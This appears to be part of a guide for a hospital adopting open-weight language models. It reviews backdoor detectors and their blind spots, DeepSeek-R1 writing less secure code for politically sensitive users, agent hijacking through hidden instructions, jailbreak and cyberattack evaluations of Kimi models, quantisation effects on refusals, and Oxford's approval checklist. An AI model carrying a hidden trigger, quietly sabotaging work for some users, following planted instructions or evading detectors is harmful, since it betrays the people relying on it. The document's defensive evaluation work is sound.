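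In total, the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained to produce a fixed sentence, or 88%. In the five it missed, either the second step lost the trigger or the third did not rank it in the top ten. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner returned a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The scanner raised no false alarms on thirteen clean models. By the same calculation as for the hospital's notes, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 21%. At the scale of Hugging Face, even a 1% rate would flag about 20,000 clean models for investigation.

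Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does, which is true of the search for candidates but less so of the final check. To detect the fixed sentence, the scanner looks for answers that suddenly resemble each other, which would catch any fixed output. To detect the insecure code, it runs a program that counts security flaws. A backdoor that halved drug doses would pass both checks, so a hospital would need to think of measuring doses to detect it.

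Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other gaps. The scanner needs the weights, so it can't examine a hosted model. It may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and nobody has tried it on models that also process images. The research paper adds that it focuses on fixed strings, so it could miss a trigger that depends on context. The hospital should scan the quantised file it runs, because quantisation can bring out behaviour that the original doesn't show.

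### Detectors since February

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the Microsoft scanner on a backdoor they had planted and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned data. Some triggers may leave little to memorise. One of their models quotes Voldemort whenever a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, a trigger that has no fixed string for the model to repeat.

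Their own detector trains a second model, which they assume to be clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't contain the trigger, so the second model never learns the backdoor. The detector then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models differ. On prompts with the Harry Potter trigger, the difference was 204 standard deviations above normal. On prompts that only came close to the trigger, it was about 3.7 standard deviations above normal, so an auditor could get a hint of the backdoor without finding the exact trigger.

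The ranking was less accurate for other backdoors. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant prompts fill the top ten places and a random order scores about 0.01, the Harry Potter model scored 0.74 and a copy of Anthropic's sleeper agent scored 0.34. The test was also somewhat easy, because the researchers had made sure that the pool included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a ward code used at one hospital.

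The method also needs a clean model to start from. If the hospital suspects whoever fine-tuned its model, it can use the original model, provided it has correctly identified which one that is. If it suspects the original developer, it can use a model from a different family, but then it has to trust that model instead.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with about 800 backdoored models, based on six originals of 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. Gradient-based search methods, often used to find jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), found jailbreaks but never recovered a trigger.

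Trying tokens one at a time worked better. The planted trigger was the most effective candidate in 14 of 28 cases and among the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added the trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, and they inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A real defender would know neither the trigger nor its position, but could feasibly try the whole vocabulary in a few positions if the trigger were a single token.

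In some models the trigger was hard to pick out because almost anything worked. One model was supposed to label harmful messages as unsafe, but 97% of random tokens made it label them as safe. Hughes and colleagues consider this useful because a model so easy to fool is suspicious even if nobody finds the trigger. They also found that backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to ten points, while scores on other benchmarks barely changed. An auditor would need a clean version of the model to notice such a shift.

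Triggers based on meaning remain the hardest to find, although related phrases can also set them off. A Llama model that had learned to stop refusing when prompted with phrases for Joe Biden also did so with phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. Another group of models in *ToxScreen* produced negative text about one famous person whenever he came up, with no special trigger word. Searching through tokens can't find this behaviour unless the auditor already suspects that person. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the situation that triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

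All these results come from models that researchers deliberately poisoned, mostly by fine-tuning. They show which kinds of backdoor a detector can find, but not how often it would find one that a capable attacker designed to evade published detectors. Hughes and colleagues tried one such design, which penalises a model during training for any change in its behaviour on clean inputs. It could hide a backdoor that changed the tone of answers, but it mostly stopped models from learning one that removed refusals, and it wrecked the 8-billion-parameter model altogether.

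### DeepSeek and the word "Tibet"

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports the best-known case of suspicious behaviour in a popular open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. The researchers ran the weights directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the results. They gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied one irrelevant detail in its standing instructions, whom the code was for. They tested 121 versions of this detail and had the model answer each prompt five times, which produced 30,250 answers. Another language model judged how secure the code was, and agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85.

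With no added detail, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but these figures give 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to less secure code.

With only 250 answers for each version of the detail, a gap of eight points is a little over twice the standard error, and one or two of the 120 comparisons would probably rise that much by chance. CrowdStrike reports that several results were statistically significant but doesn't describe any correction for the number of comparisons. The overall finding is more convincing than the Tibet figure alone, because the words that had an effect were ones the Chinese government considers sensitive, and a smaller model trained on R1's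 outputs showed the same pattern, often more strongly.

The refusals are harder to attribute to chance. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes wrote a full plan for the task in its reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal as its final answer. The researchers were running the bare weights, so the refusals must have come from training.

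CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a developer following them might train a model to respond negatively to certain groups. This training could then have generalised, so that the model also did worse work for those groups. CrowdStrike likens this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere.

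The measurements fit both this explanation and a deliberate backdoor. The size of the effect counts somewhat against a backdoor, since a saboteur would presumably want more than eight extra flawed answers in a hundred, and the triggers that researchers plant often work most of the time. Showing intent would require evidence from inside the company, such as training examples that pair these words with insecure code, and DeepSeek has not released its training data. A developer in Lhasa who relies on the model has the same problem either way. CrowdStrike advises testing a coding assistant in the setting where people will use it, since general benchmarks would not have revealed the difference.

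### Whether anyone has found one in use

As of early December 2026, no published report appears to have shown a deliberate backdoor in a widely used open-weight model. The known examples on Hugging Face, including the two in Microsoft's test, are models that people poisoned for research and labelled as such. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody has scanned the popular models with a detector that reliably finds every kind of backdoor.

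Meanwhile, backdoors are getting easier to plant. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes a technique called Lazarus, which makes small changes to a model, without retraining it, so that an agent runs an attacker's command when it meets the trigger. Microsoft's own scanner probably can't detect this kind of backdoor, because a model that never trained on poisoned examples has none to repeat. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), also at Microsoft, warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

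Attackers can hide a backdoor most easily in a derivative model. Harabor and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals upload most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Their weights are supposed to differ from the original model's, so a user who compares the two can't easily tell whether the changes include a backdoor.

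The harm a backdoor can do depends partly on what the owner lets the model do. Lazarus is dangerous because an agent can run commands. The hospital's model only writes summaries, so if it has no access to other systems, a trigger can at worst produce a bad summary. A doctor might catch this by checking the summary against the notes, but doctors use the model to avoid reading the notes.

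## Government tests of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Few organisations could run the backdoor experiments themselves. A hospital, for example, might instead look for an audit by a more skilled organisation that does not sell models, and governments now publish some of these audits. In 2026, British and American evaluators tested two open-weight models that they do not operate, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

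### Who the evaluators are

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI is the AI industry's main contact in the US government for testing and research, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research arm of the British science and technology department. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI has tested leading models since November 2023 in areas that matter for national security and public safety.

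Both bodies can test a model and publish what they find, but neither is a regulator, so they can't order a developer to change or withdraw it. With a closed model, they also depend on the developer for any special access, such as a version with the safeguards turned off. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June was based on export controls, which CAISI cannot impose.

### The July assessment of Kimi K3

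Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They called the assessment preliminary because it used a small set of tests, and the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which ones they could run. It covered only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

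One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each milestone it reaches in exploiting them, up to full control of the target. The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives more exact ExploitBench scores.

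| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 never gained full control of a target on ExploitBench, while the US models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the best closed models had completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own once someone had given it a way in. They added that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that its designers had deliberately left a route through it.

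The institutes did not name the US models, and they tested them with some safeguards disabled. K3 kept the safeguards Moonshot had given it, but these did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore compare what the models can do rather than what the public could get them to do, since an ordinary customer of the American companies would have had to get past the safeguards that were disabled for the tests.

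### Three successes against two

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot released the weights in November. On 8 December the British institute published its own results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), which compares the model with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) gives the detailed scores.

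| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (small company, basic protections) | 3 full attacks in 10 attempts, average step 20 of 23 | 2 in 10, average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced (a harder version) | 1 in 10 | 0 in 10, best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy (the hardest) | 0 in 12 | 0 in 12 |

Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to jailbreak or modify it. They tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled. Kimi still performed about as well as the leading closed models of June, despite whatever Moonshot had removed. Outsiders can't measure how much difference the removal made without a copy of the model from before it.

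*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos. The $42 covers only the successful run, so if failed runs cost about the same, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would spend roughly $140 per success.

Three successes in ten do not show that Kimi is better than a model with two. If a model succeeds in a share p of n attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate (the Wilson interval) is

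[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Kimi succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 11% to 60% for its success rate. Mythos succeeded in 2 of 10, which gives about 6% to 51%. The two ranges mostly overlap. If two models both had a true success rate of 25% and made ten attempts each, chance alone would produce a gap of at least one success about four times in five.

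The same counts don't show that the models are equal, either. A 95% interval for the difference between them runs from 26 percentage points in Mythos's favour to 44 in Kimi's. Faisal reports AISI's caution that modest differences can't be ruled out, but the success counts alone don't rule out quite large ones either. The average steps, 20 and 19, are better evidence that the models are close, because they also include the failed attempts. AISI would need about 290 attempts per model to distinguish a true success rate of 30% from one of 20% with reasonable reliability. At $42 each, Kimi's attempts would cost around $12,000, which a government could afford.

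Twelve failures in twelve attempts on Zero Energy are still compatible with a success rate as high as 22%. According to Faisal, AISI concludes that neither model can compromise a well-secured network with no known weaknesses. Twelve attempts are too few to support such a firm conclusion. But the test can distinguish between models with very different abilities, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the same network in every run they completed.

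### How many months open models lag in cyber capability

These results matter to a hospital even if it never runs Kimi, because people who attack hospitals can use the model. The British institute therefore tracks how long open-weight models take to match the cyber capability of closed ones, and treats that delay as time for defenders to prepare.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) matches each open model to the closed model it performs most like and counts the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. These results put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI gives the simulated networks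 less weight because it has fewer of them, and thinks it may slightly underestimate open models because it did not tune its setup for them.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the lag between closed and open-weight models has stayed roughly the same. Its weights followed a few weeks later. Closed models improved unusually fast in spring 2026, so the open-weight models that follow them are now more capable too. Martin reports that AISI cites a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027.

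CAISI uses a statistical model from educational testing, in which AI models are the students and tasks are the exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI fits these numbers to all the results at once and converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored that model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

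This method put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, on tests that also covered mathematics, science and software. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose put it only about two months behind. Any single figure for the lag, including the roughly four months that Mozilla and Epoch AI give, therefore depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber capability, so the two governments agree on that point. CAISI's estimate for Kimi K3 was less certain than its estimates for other models because it came from ExploitBench alone.

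### The broader test of DeepSeek in 2025

The Kimi tests are about attackers. An organisation that wants to use a model has other concerns, such as whether an outsider can turn the model against the organisation. CAISI examined some of these concerns in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 public and private benchmarks.

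One set of tests covered agent hijacking, which CAISI defines as an attack in which somebody hides malicious instructions in data that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent may then follow those instructions instead of its user's. A hospital would be exposed to this if it let its model read incoming referral letters and send messages. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on leading US models. In the simulation, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. NIST announced only the ratio, so the rates could have been 1% for the US models and 12% for R1-0528, or 5% and 60%.

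CAISI also asked openly malicious questions using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 answered 94% of them, while the US models answered 8%. On politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. These narratives still appeared in a small share of answers, which TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts at 5% for V3.1 in English and 12% in Chinese.

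These figures describe models that newer ones have replaced, and later evaluations have each repeated only part of the set.

| Model tested | Published | Capability | Agent hijacking | Jailbreaks or refusals | Political censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Broad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Broad | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Broad | No | No | No |
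| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Broad | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber only | No | Cyber only | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | Cyber only | No | Cyber only | No |

CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking the political questions in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A hospital that tested only in English would miss most of this agreement. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September, so the scores can't be compared with DeepSeek's earlier ones.

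GLM-5.2 did much better on security than the DeepSeek models had, so the DeepSeek results are a poor guide to Chinese models in general. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI's software searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused exploit-building work when CAISI didn't state a malicious purpose.

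### The release that governments tested and the copy a hospital runs

An audit applies most directly to the files and settings the auditor used. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose an 8-bit version because Z.ai appears to serve that one to its customers. To check that neither the quantisation nor its own setup had damaged the model, it repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results. It warns that tests of the same model through an API could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

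According to Faisal, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro through an API. The API presumably ran the same weights that Moonshot published, but an API's operator also chooses its filters and settings. The test also didn't cover the code that comes with the download. Users who follow the standard loading instructions on the model's Hugging Face page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, allow the repository's own code to run, so they are trusting that code as well as the weights.

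K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights at 8 bits each, or about 2.8 terabytes. Quantising it to 4 bits would halve its size but produce a model that no government had tested. The capability findings would probably still hold, apart from small changes in accuracy. The refusals are less certain to survive, especially if somebody has also fine-tuned the copy. CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on misuse because it tested no versions with the refusals removed.

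Resistance to hijacking depends partly on the software and instructions around the model, which the hospital chooses. Even a small change to the instructions can affect a model's performance. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics benchmarks fell by 5% to 10%. If somebody between the developer and the hospital added a backdoor, an audit of the original model would not detect it.

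The hospital can still use the audit as a baseline, as CAISI used Z.ai's figures. It could run one of the public benchmarks on its own copy and investigate if the score is far below the published one. This would catch a faulty quantisation, but it would be less useful for deciding whether the model summarises patient notes safely, which no government evaluator in the table tested. Governments also concentrate on the most capable models, and a hospital with one server will probably run a much smaller one.

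### Whether the evaluators are impartial

CAISI, which evaluates Chinese models, is part of the US Commerce Department, which promotes their American competitors. When the DeepSeek results were published, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its work to advance American leadership in AI. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes one response saying that the evaluation confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models.

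An evaluator in this position can influence the result by choosing which models to compare, without falsifying any measurements. Hansen (2025) notes that the four US models did not include xAI's Grok, which has produced misinformation and hateful language. Including it might have made the US models look worse. The finding that DeepSeek cost more to use also came from a comparison with one US model, GPT-5-mini, which was 35% cheaper on average for similar performance.

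CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest US model on five of seven benchmarks, and it reported GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. For the V4 evaluation, it committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not drop those on which DeepSeek did well. Both the favourable results and this commitment are some evidence of impartiality. The commitment is the better evidence, because whether a result favours a Chinese model reveals little about bias when American officials can present a weak model as proof of US dominance and a strong one as a threat. Shen, for example, reported K3's low scores as a challenge to anxiety in Washington about Chinese models.

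The British institute also has ties to a developer, since it tests Anthropic's models before release by arrangement with the company. But testing by a second government makes it harder for one country's politics to decide the outcome.

Anyone who suspects that a test of an open-weight model is biased can repeat it. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private security company Irregular, found that K3 clearly outperformed GLM-5.2 but had no verified successes on the hardest set of tasks. Irregular's tests were different from the two governments' tests, but they ranked the models in the same order.

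Repeating the tests exactly is harder. ExploitBench is public, but CAISI's hijacking test is private. Evaluators have a good reason for secrecy, because a developer could train a model on published questions, but it means that critics with access to the model may be unable to rerun the test. The test setup can also affect results. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report on the model, with an error of 0.9 points, and 24.4% in the joint assessment two weeks later.

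The comparison models also make the results harder to verify independently. A university with rented servers could run Kimi K3 through ExploitBench to check its 32%, but to check the American models' 76%, it would have to find out which models the institutes used and persuade their developers to turn off the safeguards.

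## Oxford University's checks before an open model is used

Governments test developers' releases, but each organisation still has to decide whether to give a particular model file access to confidential records. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* is a checklist for making that decision before staff use an open model with university data, connect it to internal systems or build it into their work. Each check requires particular evidence, and most establish only a fairly narrow point.

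| Check | Evidence | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Verified account, matching website, history of earlier uploads | Who probably uploaded the model | Somebody using the publisher's stolen credentials |
| Model card | The full card and any linked papers | How the publisher claims to have made the model | False claims and omissions |
| Base model | The declared parent and the parent's own origin | Which faults and licence terms may carry over | A parent that the uploader hid |
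| Training data | A disclosed dataset | Likely sources of bias and legal trouble | A few poisoned documents among billions |
| Version | Commit hash, revision ID or release tag | Which files the organisation approved | Changes to the software that runs them |
| File format | A safetensors file, or a written reason for an exception | That loading the weights runs no hidden code | Harmful behaviour in the weights |
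| Integrity | Hashes from the original repository | That the download matches the hub's copy | A file that somebody altered on the hub |
| Updates | A review of each new revision before adoption | Whether the new version still suits the use | Unreported faults in the old version |
| Isolation | A first run with test data and no access to internal systems | How the model behaves where it can do little damage | Behaviour that depends on real data or a rare trigger |
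| Approval | Saved test results, a named owner, a review date | Who answers for the decision | An owner who signs without reading |

The commit hash is the safest of the three kinds of version record, because a publisher can move a release tag to different files. Staff must also read the licence, scan the files for malicious code and search incident databases for the model and related models.

### A question most models would fail

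Approval depends on three questions, and a "no" to any of them should pause the process. The first is whether the organisation can trace where the model came from and what data it was trained on. If it can't, the instruction is "Do not proceed".

Read literally, this rules out almost every popular open model, since none of the sixteen releases that Mozilla examined came with an account of its training data. An earlier checklist item is less strict. Under it, staff check whether the developer disclosed the dataset and, if not, consider the resulting risks, which implies that they may accept some.

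The softer version is the better rule. A full list of the training data would help with questions of copyright and bias, but nobody could read billions of pages to find 250 poisoned ones. A strict rule that most departments have to break also leaves no record of why they broke it. Oxford could instead require a named person to accept in writing that the list is incomplete or missing.

### A department that wants to summarise patient notes

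Suppose the hospital adopts the checklist, and its geriatrics department asks to use a model it found on Hugging Face. One stranger fine-tuned the model on medical text, and another quantised it to four bits in the GGUF format.

This request fails at the integrity check. Oxford tells staff to download only from the original source and to avoid re-uploaded copies unless somebody has validated them separately. The quantised file is a re-upload, and the original repository has no hash for it. The checklist also doesn't mention GGUF. Unlike pickle, GGUF doesn't store Python instructions, so a reviewer could reasonably accept the format but would have to write down the reasoning.

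The simplest approach is again to start from the developer's original weights, this time fine-tuning them on the hospital's own discharge letters before quantising. The fine-tuned weights may contain details memorised from those letters, so the hospital has to guard the weights file as carefully as its patient records.

Fine-tuning can also undo the developer's safety work. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies in which as few as 100 harmless training examples severely weakened a model's safeguards.

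### What the tests should look for

Oxford requires a fixed set of tests, including tests for jailbreaks, hidden instructions in the input, invented facts, bias, leaks of sensitive data and task-specific misuse. Research on clinical summaries gives a better idea of what the set should contain.

Omissions deserve the most attention. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient records. Most of the feedback was positive, but when doctors reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented details. Invented details can also be serious. One summary, for example, described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the notes recorded it as "moderate".

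The test set also needs complex cases, because a set of only straightforward ones, such as routine hip replacements, would make the model look better than it is. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* found that fine-tuned models running inside a hospital could write acceptable discharge notes, but their performance fell as cases became more complex.

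The hospital can check for bias using the method in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025). Rickman took 617 real care records from a London council, made a second version of each with the person's gender changed, had two open models summarise both versions and compared the results. Llama 3 treated men and women alike. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often, which could affect who gets care. Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the method works on any model.

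The hospital should also run some notes with next year's date in them, because a date can trigger a backdoor. And it should compare the model with the alternatives, because otherwise it might take the model's error rate as normal for the task. *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* found potentially harmful errors in 10% and 8.3% of the reports that two older open models had rewritten for patients, and in none of GPT-4o's.

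### Why the hospital has to test its own setup

The same weights can behave differently in different software. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on a reference program and on five inference engines (programs that load a model and generate its text), keeping the weights, prompts and hardware the same. A small DeepSeek model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference program but 61.9% on Ollama, a popular engine. Ollama uses llama.cpp internally, and the model scored 78.2% on llama.cpp alone, so Ollama's settings are more likely to be the cause than the file format. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks also varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines.

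Scores for three of the five models varied by less than half a point on the same mathematics test. Many combinations are therefore fine, but the hospital can't tell beforehand whether its own is one of them.

Quantisation can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests without making its text worse. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A hospital that checked only the quality of its summaries would have approved all nine. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods, and none used Q4_K_M, a llama.cpp format.

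Refusals can also become more common. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave 400 jailbreak prompts to a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The model complied with 45% of them at full precision and 35% at four bits, but the 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style. A summariser with this fault might decline to process notes about an overdose. Q4_K_M again caused no measurable change in the two models Kaya tried it on, so it looks like a sensible choice for the hospital, though the evidence comes only from models with about 7 billion weights or fewer.

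A version record therefore has to cover more than the weights. Jain (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, spent four months running open models for programming work and came to treat the unit of deployment as the combination of the model's exact revision, quantisation, engine build, conversation template, context settings and the program that sends the requests. On one of his machines, a missing compiler made the engine switch to different code without warning. Recording only the model's name is not enough. In the tests for *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026), Ollama loaded a file from its own registry that differed from the weights the other engines used.

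### How to tell whether a change made things worse

Any change to that combination is a reason to repeat the tests, but even a harmless change will alter many answers. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), swapping one component inside an engine changed the text on 39% to 55% of prompts. Kaya found that 8-bit copies, which are nearly identical to the original, changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts without shifting the overall rate of harmful answers.

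The hospital should compare the old and new setups on the same notes, and count how many summaries went from good to bad and how many from bad to good. If the change made no difference, a summary whose rating changed was as likely to get worse as better. Suppose 14 summaries out of 600 get worse and 9 get better. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 40% of the time. If 18 get worse and 5 get better, that probability is about 1%, and the hospital should go back to the old setup.

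A doctor should still read every summary that got worse. A newly missing allergy matters whatever the totals are.

### The record the hospital ends up with

Oxford wants the owner, approved use, version, risk rating and next review date on file before a model goes live, along with a plan for returning to an earlier version. For the department's model, the record might look like this (the figures are invented):

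| Entry | What the hospital writes down |
|---|---|
| Owner | The department's lead consultant, by name, and a deputy |
| Approved use | Draft summaries that a doctor checks against the notes |
| Risk rating | High, because errors could harm patients |
| Source | The developer's own repository; the hospital did the fine-tuning and quantisation |
| Version and hash | Commit hash of the original, hash of the 4-bit file, engine build, template, standing instructions, context length |
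| Known gaps | The developer has not disclosed its training data; the medical director accepted this on 3 March |
| Test results | Serious omissions in 6 of 600 summaries; no difference between men and women; all prompts and outputs saved |
| Permitted data and tools | This department's notes only; no internet, no other software, no changes to records |
| Logging | Every request and summary, stored where the model can't reach them |
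| Suspension | A harmed patient, an unexplained change of hash, a serious published flaw, or three serious omissions in a weekly sample of 50 |
| Replacement | The last approved version, or doctors reading the notes as they did before |
| Next review | In six months, or after any change |

Six omissions in 600 is a rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 2.2%. If the true rate stays at 1%, the weekly sample will contain three or more serious omissions, and so raise a false alarm, about once in seventy weeks. If the rate rises to 5%, the sample will trigger a suspension in nearly half of all weeks, so the hospital would probably notice within a month.

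The logs are a safeguard, but they also create a risk because they hold copies of confidential notes. The hospital has to limit who can read them and decide when to delete them.

### Why a frozen model still needs review

The hospital changes while the model's weights stay the same. Doctors start prescribing drugs that didn't exist when the developer trained the model, and the hospital redesigns its forms. A bed manager may use the summaries to decide who can go home, although the department tested them only as drafts for a doctor to check. These changes would not trigger an alert, because the model file and its hash would be the same.

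Attackers also learn new techniques, and researchers find flaws in the software around the model. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) covers logging, monitoring and update management once a system is in use. Oxford asks for a way of handling security notices from the provider. Nobody will send these notices to the hospital, so a member of staff has to look for them, say once a month.

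Fixing a flaw in the engine usually means installing a new build, which may change the summaries. A hospital with a saved test set can check the new build in a few days, but a hospital without one has to either keep a known security hole or run an untested model.

### Who pays when there is no supplier

Suppose a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, the doctor doesn't notice the omission, and the patient is injured. The patient will probably claim against the hospital. If the hospital then wants to recover the money from someone else, it usually needs an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover another party's losses.

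The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (August 2026) warns that organisations hosting their own open models may have no such promise from a provider, either for claims that an output infringes copyright or for harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory outputs. The loss then stays with the hospital or its insurer. The hospital could try to sue the developer, but common licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 disclaim warranties and liability. Since the hospital fine-tuned and quantised the model itself, it would also struggle to prove that the developer caused the omission.

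Copyright claims over training data are a partial exception. Cooley notes that these claims have generally targeted developers rather than the organisations that use their models, although the law is unsettled.

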